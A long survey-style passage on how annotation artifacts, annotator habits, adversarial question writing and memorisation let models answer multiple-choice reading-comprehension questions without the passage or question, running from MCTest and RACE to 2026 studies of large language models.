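To test whether MCTest's simple stories were part of its problem, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* used passages from seven sources, including MCTest, RACE, ReClor's graduate admission tests, Wikipedia, and the online magazine *Slate*. Crowdworkers who had passed the qualification tests wrote 620 four-option questions for each source. Half the workers wrote freely, and the other half had to try to write questions that a model would get wrong. The paper measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models.

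MCTest's passages produced the largest gap between people and models, at 21.1 points on questions with high human agreement, compared with 14.8 for ReClor and 11.0 for *Slate*. People did best on the questions about MCTest's stories, and models did worst on them. The researchers had expected the hardest passages to produce the hardest questions. Among workers who wrote freely, the gap for MCTest was only one point larger than for ReClor, but even that would be surprising if children's stories led to easy questions. Passage length and vocabulary made little difference. Word matching probably did well on MCTest in 2013 because of how people wrote the questions, not because the stories were simple.

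The researchers also withheld parts of the items and found no severe artifacts for any source. But they had only 4,340 questions, divided among seven sources and two ways of writing them, so a model had few examples to learn the writers' habits from.

### Four endings that can all be right

The design of *Possible Stories* keeps writers from giving the right option special care. Workers first read a four-sentence story and wrote new endings without knowing the questions. The story's original ending and three of the new ones became the options. Workers then wrote questions for which exactly one of the four endings was right, and an ending that was wrong for one question was often right for another. The dataset has 4,533 questions about 1,313 stories.

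In one story, Cindy puts a short fence around her vegetables to keep out groundhogs. The story has four possible endings: the groundhogs climb over the fence and eat the seedlings, some other creature eats the vegetables, spikes on the fence solve the problem, or Cindy has a good harvest. The second ending is the right answer to a question about what happens if there are other hungry animals, and the fourth is the right answer to one about the most positive outcome for the crops.

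DeBERTa scored 29.1% on these questions when given only the options, compared with 46.6% on RACE. Part of the difference comes from the dataset's design. Two workers each wrote two questions per story, and each worker's two questions had to have different answers, so no ending could be right for more than two of the four questions. Given the published distribution of questions and answers, a model that always chose the ending that was right most often for each story would score only about 50%. Gardner and colleagues' statistical test found no single word in the options that was significantly associated with right answers, compared with 84 such words in Cosmos QA, though the test finds fewer words in a small dataset.

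The story was almost unnecessary, since DeBERTa scored 88.5% with the full input and 86.4% without the story. Anyone who sees the question about the most positive outcome can pick the good harvest without knowing about the fence. One worker told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write questions that needed the story, except perhaps for small children. The design removed clues from the options but moved the information into the question, so the dataset tests common sense more than reading.

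### The habits of individual writers

Even with good rules, a dataset can reflect the habits of the few people who write most of it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined this in MultiNLI's sentence pairs and two multiple-choice datasets without passages, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Adding the identity of each item's writer to BERT's input raised its accuracy by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA, 1.7 on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on MultiNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance.

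BERT could also recognise some of the writers. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 of 80%. The researchers then tested BERT on questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. For all five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random questions, though the test sets were small. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

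To check whether some writers just wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on the two multiple-choice datasets, so an unfamiliar style had caused much of the difficulty. They recommended using different writers for training and test questions. This stops a model from scoring higher by learning one person's style, but it doesn't remove habits that all the writers share, such as making the right answer longest.

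Malaviya and colleagues, who had logged how their workers wrote reading questions, studied why some relied on shortcuts. They gave 49 workers trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and workers who fell for them also tended to use more shortcuts when writing. Shortcuts were not noticeably more common with longer passages or after a worker had written several questions, so difficulty and tiredness don't seem to explain them. This is a reason to choose writers carefully. It may also explain why Nangia and colleagues' expert-feedback group, which was heavily selected, wrote harder questions.

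### Writing against a live model

Richardson and colleagues had proposed running a question-answering system while people wrote questions, and rejecting any that were too easy for it. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this on a large scale. Mechanical Turk workers read Wikipedia passages, mostly about history and American football, and wrote questions that required steps such as adding, counting or comparing. BiDAF, a neural model that marks a span of the passage as its answer, attempted each question in the background, and workers could submit only the questions it got wrong.

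Collecting 96,567 questions this way cost only about $60,000, or 62 cents each. People scored an F1 of 96.4% on them and BERT scored 32.7%, although BERT had done well on SQuAD. But workers could beat BiDAF without writing subtle questions, because BiDAF can only select a span of text from the passage, and an answer that has to be calculated often doesn't appear there. In the training set, 45% of the questions had no answer that a span model could mark.

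The same limitation affects DROP's partial-input scores. A model without the question reached an F1 of 2.3%, and one without the passage reached 8.6%. Dua and colleagues hoped this meant DROP had few artifacts. However, both models could only select spans, so they mostly couldn't produce answers that required calculation. The maximum score without the question is also low, as on SQuAD, because about 16 questions share each test passage.

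*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) better shows what a live model can miss, because all its answers are in the passage. Its questions are meant to require the reader to work out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. For example, one passage says that Emperor Basil I excelled at "it", and the reader has to look in an earlier sentence for the name of the game. The live model was BERT, trained on SQuAD, and workers could submit a question only if BERT's answer differed from theirs.

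By design, that copy of BERT would score zero on the more than 24,000 questions. After the researchers retrained it on Quoref's training questions, it scored an F1 of 66.4%, compared with 93.4% for people. Some of the gain may be real skill at tracing references. But the right answer was the first or most frequently named entity in the passage for 51% of the questions BERT got right, and for only 12% of those it got wrong. A copy trained without the questions scored 29.3%, almost always by naming the most frequent entity. Onishi and colleagues had suppressed this clue in Who-did-What three years earlier.

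Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, looked for more shortcuts in Quoref. A model trained without questions solved 21.5% of the development set. Another, trained on only the sentence most similar to each question, solved 50.7%, although it had little chance to learn to connect sentences. They argued that the model used to screen questions as workers wrote them had missed these shortcuts partly because it was trained on SQuAD. It may have failed on a question because the clue was unfamiliar, and a model trained on Quoref could then learn that clue.

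Wu and colleagues then tried written rules instead. They chose Quoref passages with many names and pronouns, and asked a computer science student to write questions linking two expressions in different sentences. The model trained without questions solved 11.6% of the resulting 200 questions, and the one trained on single sentences solved 35.4%. Full models scored 13 to 18 points lower on these questions than on Quoref. The sample is small and comes from one student, whose writing the models had not trained on. Still, the result suggests that giving a writer exact requirements for each question can work better than having a model reject the easy ones.

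The study of passage sources allows a direct comparison, because it assigned workers at random to write freely or against a live model. That model was UnifiedQA, which had trained on many question-answering datasets, including MCTest. Workers had three attempts to fool it and earned an extra dollar if they succeeded. On questions with high human agreement, the results in per cent were:

| | Written freely | Written against UnifiedQA |
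|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 75.9 | 29.0 |
| Average of eight other models | 85.2 | 70.5 |
| People | 94.0 | 92.0 |

The other models lost 15 points, about a third of UnifiedQA's loss, so most of the added difficulty was specific to the live model. Workers also learned what would fool UnifiedQA, and wrote more questions beginning with "how many" and more generic ones such as "which of the following is correct?". Using a live model can therefore make a dataset less varied as well as harder.

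### Answering against the clock

Richardson and colleagues also proposed removing questions that people answer too quickly. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test with a time limit. Their passages are stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than those in RACE. They used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each passage in full, wrote ten four-option questions about it, and earned $21.05 an hour on average.

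Five crowdworkers then tried each question under a time limit. They read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. After that the text disappeared, and they had five seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit and also judged whether the question had a single best answer.

If most of the timed workers got a question wrong but the untimed readers got it right, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus. This gave writers a reason to avoid shortcuts without writing for the weaknesses of a particular model. The researchers removed ambiguous questions but kept the easy ones, and reported scores for both the full set of 6,737 questions and the 3,360 hard ones. They also minimized the overlap between the writers of training and test questions, as Geva and colleagues had recommended.

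Choosing the option with the most words from the text scored only 26.6%, so word matching hardly worked. The best model was a version of DeBERTa that was first trained on RACE and then given excerpts selected by a search program. It scored 55.4% on the whole test set and 46.1% on the hard half, compared with 93.5% and 89.1% for people. Without the text, the model scored 43.3% and 38.2%, which implies about 48% on the easy half. The time limit therefore separated out many of the guessable questions, probably because workers who ran out of time could still guess from the options.

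Writing better questions did not remove all annotation artifacts. The next table compares accuracy without the passage across the four-option datasets, before and after correction for guessing.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | RoBERTa | 47.1 | 29 |
| OneStopQA | RoBERTa | 37.2 | 16 |
| Expert feedback | RoBERTa | 42.8 | 24 |
| RACE | DeBERTa | 60.1 | 47 |
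| Possible Stories | DeBERTa | 86.4 | 82 |
| QuALITY | DeBERTa | 43.3 | 24 |
| QuALITY, hard half | DeBERTa | 38.2 | 18 |

OneStopQA and the hard half of QuALITY do best, and both relied on people who tried to answer before reading the passage properly. But the results depend heavily on the model. In the rows for RACE, DeBERTa could answer far more questions than RoBERTa. The carefully written datasets also have much less training data, because careful writing is expensive. QuALITY has only 2,523 training questions. At $9.10 per question, the whole dataset cost about as much as DROP, which has fourteen times as many questions.

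A time limit also works only if the text is long. One of Malaviya and colleagues answered 79.79% of their questions after seeing each passage for 30 seconds, but those passages were at most 250 words long. With a text of 5,000 tokens, a timed reader may fail because the right paragraph is hard to find. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 QuALITY questions to test models that can take in long texts, reports that most of QuALITY's questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. It added questions that required the whole story, such as how many words it contains, although a program can answer that one by counting the words without understanding them.

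## 2023 to 2026: large language models that answer from the options alone

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, proposed a measure based on how a model spreads its confidence over the options of each question. Unlike the model's accuracy without the passage, this measure can show whether a dataset contains some questions that give away the answer outright or many questions with weak distractors.

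They presented it at FEVER, a workshop on automatic fact checking, and tried it on three datasets with passages: Cosmos QA, ReClor and RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE. For each dataset, they trained ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT, on full items and on items with parts missing. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chance is 25 per cent.

| | RACE++ | Cosmos QA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
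| Options only | 41.8 | 57.4 | 49.0 |
| Question and options | 57.3 | 68.5 | 51.8 |
| Passage and options | 68.2 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Full input | 85.0 | 84.5 | 69.8 |

### The effective number of options

The measure starts from the probabilities P(y) that a model without the passage gives to the options. Their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

H = −(the sum of P(y) log₂ P(y) over all options *y*)

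and the effective number of options is

N = 2^H

With four options, *N* is 4 if the model finds them all equally likely, and 1 if it is certain of one.

One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and a reader can rule out the traditionally male names without the passage. Suppose two of the four options are male names, and the model gives each of those a probability of 5% and each of the others 45%. The entropy is then H = 2 × 0.45 × 1.152 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.322 = 1.469 bits, and the effective number of options, N = 2^H, is about 2.8. If the model gave the male names 0% and the other two 50% each, N would be exactly 2. The measure depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. ELECTRA was slightly overconfident, so the researchers adjusted its probabilities until its average confidence equaled its accuracy.

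Without the passage, ELECTRA's effective number of options was close to 1 on a sizeable group of RACE++ questions and between 2 and 3 on others. The dataset therefore contains both questions that give away their answers and questions with one or two weak distractors. Three graduate students, also working without the passages, got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest effective numbers and 32% on the 100 with the highest. The model got 99% and 24%. Berzak and colleagues had found that people and RoBERTa guessed the same RACE questions correctly no more often than chance would predict. The two results are compatible because the 200 questions come from the two extremes of a 5,642-question test set.

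Liusie and colleagues also measured how much the passage helps with each question, by subtracting the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it. Reading the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 questions with the largest difference and by about 25 points on the 50 with the smallest. For a few questions the difference was negative, so the model was more certain without the passage. It was often wrong on these, because the passage contradicted normal expectations. Such questions are good tests of reading, so a test designer should not discard them just because they score lowest.

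### Weak distractors or world knowledge

Liusie and colleagues attribute the passage-free scores partly to weak distractors and partly to world knowledge, but they did not measure how much each contributes. Their other results allow a rough estimate. After correction for guessing, the model could answer 32% of ReClor from the options alone and 36% when it also saw the question, so almost all of its passage-free success on ReClor came from the options. Adding the question raised the share from 22% to 43% on RACE++, where about half of the success therefore depended on the question, and from 43% to 58% on Cosmos QA.

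The researchers also tested each model on the other datasets. The model trained on RACE++ without passages scored 54.0% on Cosmos QA, or 39% after correction. A version trained on RACE++ options alone scored 21.4%, slightly below chance. The first model therefore benefited from something it had learned about matching questions with answers, not from patterns in the wording of RACE++ options. This general skill could account for up to two thirds of the 58%.

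The skill involves both world knowledge and ruling out implausible distractors, and the two overlap. Recognising that a name is male takes knowledge, and the name is a weak distractor because most readers have that knowledge.

Some questions on a good exam can also be answered without the passage. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports accuracy of 49% to 51% without the passage on exams for learners of English at four levels, compared with 59% on RACE++. The harder exams were no harder to guess, so their extra difficulty came from the reading. But at one of the two advanced levels, the model scored only 57% with the passage, less than six points above its score without it.

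Large language models can answer questions by following written instructions, called a prompt, without the thousands of training questions that ELECTRA needed. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, prompted 11 recent models to answer 380 RACE questions without the passages. The scores ranged from 47.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to 67.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, or 29% to 57% after correction for guessing. The weakest model matched the score that RoBERTa had reached in 2020 after training on RACE. With the passages, the models scored between 87% and 96%.

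### Answering without the question

Research on large language models has mostly used benchmarks (standard test sets) without passages, and has withheld the question instead. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four openly available models only the options from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always chose the most common answer letter. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%.

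These models saw only 5 to 25 examples in the prompt, so most of what they used must have come from their general training. They also compared the options with one another. Their accuracy on ARC and MMLU was lower when the researchers showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct, instead of showing all four together.

HellaSwag's high score probably reflects the difference between its human-written right endings and its machine-written distractors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine all 10,042 validation questions. The model flagged utterly implausible wording in the distractors of 85% of the questions, and language errors in 69% of the sets of distractors but only 24% of the right endings. One distractor, for example, recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

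Chizhov and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 picked the right ending for 70% of the questions without the context and 92% with it. Across all their models, removing the context left an average of 68% of predictions unchanged, and they concluded that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That overstates the result, because a model may use the context and arrive at the ending it would have guessed anyway. The 70% accuracy is stronger evidence because it directly measures how often the endings were enough.

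The researchers also proposed GoldenSwag, a filtered subset of HellaSwag with fewer of these problems. The filter removed clues that prompted models had used, so these models do worse on the subset without the context, as intended. But it left other clues that a model could learn through training. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the endings alone, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

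Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing HellaSwag's faulty questions would delete most of those based on video captions and leave mainly those based on how-to articles. This might help explain the 93%, because implausible distractors are more common in the how-to questions. In the same study, another model scored 49.8% on WinoGrande without seeing the sentence, about the 50% expected by chance. WinoGrande's options are single words, which can hardly be clumsily written.

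### Distractors written by language models

Chandak and colleagues found signs that the problem gets worse when language models write the options. Their trained model scored 39% on MMLU when it saw only the options. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Chance is 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so after correction for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer from the options alone rises from 19% to 34%. The score was 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written both the questions and the options.

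These comparisons don't isolate the effect of who wrote the options, because MMLU-Pro also has different questions. A controlled test would keep the questions and right answers the same and change only the distractors.

Adding distractors can also make a test harder because some of them turn out to be correct answers. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used a set of language models as judges and estimated that 10% of questions in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro have more than one correct answer. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the right answer is "zero", but a model had added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct.

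### Free answers and shared lists of options

Chandak and colleagues propose a method without options, called answer matching. A model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the dataset's correct answer, without having to judge for itself whether the answer is true.

To check the grading, people marked 800 answers that models had given to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models, used as graders, agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and even a model with four billion parameters came close. The researchers also used mathematics problems that a program can mark reliably, and measured agreement with the program's marks by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer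 matching scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without the options.

The method doesn't suit the many questions that only make sense with their options. Keeping only questions with a single, specific answer removed more than half of the two datasets. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), other researchers automated this step with a language model that judges whether each question can stand alone and rejects any that contains a phrase like "which of the following". Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

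Replacing multiple choice with free-form answers would remove the clues in a reading test's options, but not those in its questions. If a question asks how Ines felt when the ferry did not come, "disappointed" is still the obvious answer. Datasets that never had options give some idea of how often models can answer from the question alone. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four small models answered only 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions and 3% to 9% of HotpotQA questions without the passage. A larger model would know more of the Wikipedia articles that both datasets use.

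Eltahir and colleagues keep the options but make them harder to eliminate. They take several questions about one passage, put all their options into a single list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. With five QuALITY questions, the list has 20 options, and a random guess is right 5% of the time instead of 25%. The best model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and the weakest model's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced the distractors with correct answers to questions about other passages, so the longer list did not cause the drop. The weaker models had apparently relied more on ruling out implausible options.

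This makes guessing harder, but models can still answer many questions without reading the passage. On RACE, models lost an average of 37% of their accuracy in the new format when the passages were removed. By that figure, they still matched about 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 6% for random choice among the 16 options. The format may help them, because seeing several questions and all their options together gives hints about the missing passage. Students who took the SAT reading section without passages also looked for hints across several questions.

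### Does success without the question show a flaw?

Chandak and colleagues argue that any accuracy above chance without the question casts doubt on a benchmark, because the model has no information about what is being asked. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, object that a model can sometimes infer the question from the options. If the options are four materials and only one of them conducts electricity, the question is probably about conductors.

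Two of these researchers had already tested this in 2024 by asking Llama 2 to invent a question for each set of ARC options and then answer it. They sampled 50 cases in which the model had picked the right option. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 18 of those 43 questions meant the same as the original.

The 2025 study used 12 newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Without the questions, the best model, GPT-5, scored 55.7% on ARC. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations and sorted them by strategy. Some of the strategies relied on shallow cues. For a question about how best to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers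 replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

In most explanations, the models instead recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common or tried to infer the question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% where it answered incorrectly. The researchers treat the explanations as soft evidence, since a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer. However, when they planted obvious cues, such as duplicate options, the models mentioned them.

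BenchMarker turns this argument into an automatic check. Three large language models try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If most of them choose correctly, another model compares the guessed question with the real one. The item counts as having a shortcut only if the two questions differ in meaning. The check's results matched human judgements 82% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues applied BenchMarker to 12 benchmarks, none of them a reading test with long passages. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. This was the largest gap among the 12 benchmarks. A filter that dropped every item the models answered from the options alone would delete most of TruthfulQA to remove that 6%.

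Ten models averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest when each benchmark had equal weight, but did equally well on both when each item had equal weight. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking, but removing every item that models had answered from the options alone lowered their scores. This broader filter removes many items for which a model can guess the missing question and answer it, and the model would probably have answered those correctly with the question shown. The benchmark would then look harder, but its remaining questions would not necessarily be better.

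However, a matching question is weaker evidence of reasoning than BenchMarker assumes. The models choose an answer before they guess the question, so they could pick the option that stands out and then invent a question to fit it. They could also remember the question, since BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The true share of TruthfulQA items with shortcuts is therefore probably higher than 6%.

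The defence also works less well for reading tests. In a science test, a model that infers the question and knows the answer has shown the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. But even a model that infers a reading question perfectly hasn't seen the passage, so it can only answer from world knowledge or from clues in the options. Options-only success shows that the model could answer the question without reading the passage, though it may not prove that the question was badly written.

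### Telling an artifact from a memorised answer

Large language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test itself. A model that has memorized an answer can pick it without an artifact, and rewriting the distractors to remove clues would not prevent this. RACE has been public since 2017, so memorization could explain part of the 67.4% that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored on it without the passages.

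In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested for memorised answers by removing all the information from the options. They showed models a question followed by four copies of the right answer, or by four letters with nothing after them. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do better than the baseline, and the models rarely did. The test misses answers that a model learned with the options in a different order.

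When Chizhov and colleagues removed the context from HellaSwag questions, many of the predictions that stayed the same were wrong. A model that had memorised the answers should not keep choosing wrong ones, so this suggests that the endings themselves influence the models' choices. Memorisation could still explain the questions they got right.

Asking a model to reconstruct a hidden question gives a less certain result. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of 12 models used the answer options to reconstruct about 25% of the questions in four medical benchmarks. The study used this to test whether the models had memorized the benchmarks, but Balepur and colleagues had interpreted the same ability as reasoning. An exact copy of the original wording would point to memorization, but a question that only has the same meaning could come from memorization or reasoning.

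Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a better test of whether a model had already seen the questions. He took exam questions for Ukrainian judges, which have four options and no passage, hid one distractor in each, and asked the model to reproduce it. Because an examiner invented the distractor, a model cannot work out its exact wording from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the distractors almost word for word, and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the exam.

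Ovcharov then checked whether this memory explained the models' success without the questions. Neither model did better on the items whose distractors it could reproduce, but the samples were too small to rule out an advantage of up to 14 percentage points. He also tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ended before the exam was published, and it scored barely above chance. GPT-4o is a weaker model, though, so its low score could be due to lower ability rather than to not having seen the exam. A strong model trained before the exam became public would have distinguished between these explanations, but he had none.

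BenchMarker searches the web for each question, which shows whether a model could have been trained on it but not whether it was. On MMLU, models scored 85% on the questions it found online and 75% on the others. Some of this gap may be because easier or more widely used questions are more likely to be online.

### Filtering with large language models

Researchers now also use large language models to decide which questions to keep. Eltahir and colleagues had three models answer 3,972 QuALITY questions without the passages, and dropped each question that at least two answered correctly. This removed 49.7% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had guessed at random. The same rule would have removed 64.4% of the RACE questions, leaving too few per passage for the shared lists of options, so the researchers did not filter RACE.

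*RECON* (2026), a test on long case files, used the same two-out-of-three rule but told the models to decline if they were unsure. It removed only 11.8% of its 1,604 questions. When models can decline, fewer sound questions are lost to lucky guesses, but the filter also leaves in questions whose clues are too weak for a model to answer confidently.

Eltahir and colleagues checked their filter with Qwen3-8B, which they had not used for filtering. Without the passages, it scored 33% on the remaining questions, where chance is 25%. This is a weak check because Qwen3-8B is less capable than the three filtering models. A better check would test whether a stronger model can still answer the questions without the passages.

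Ovcharov ran that test on the Ukrainian exam. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered each of the 11,990 questions eight times from the options alone, with the options shuffled each time. He dropped the questions it got right at least five times, which random guessing would do on only 2.7% of questions. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 that remained, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the same set, also from the options alone, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

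Some models seem to find clues when they only favour one position. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score that a model's habit would earn by itself:

habit score = the sum of q(j)g(j) over the four positions

Here q(j) is how often the model chooses position *j*, and g(j) is how often the right answer is there. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, and that option was right for 29% of the questions. Its habit score of 28.7% was almost the same as its actual score of 29.2%, so it gained almost nothing from reading the options. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 percentage points above its habit score of 25.0%. For most of the other models, this excess was close to zero.

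The filter found questions with real clues. On a sample of those it rejected, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. But it could find only the clues that Haiku could recognise. One exam question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor changes "minor" to "various". A model that has learned the civil code can identify the genuine legal phrase without the question.

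Rewriting the distractors did not solve the problem either. Accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, which is below chance, so a model could now beat chance by avoiding the options that looked right, as in ARC's Challenge Set. The only legal benchmark in the study without such clues was LEXam, where the options are combinations like "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, so a model that sees only the options has almost nothing to judge.
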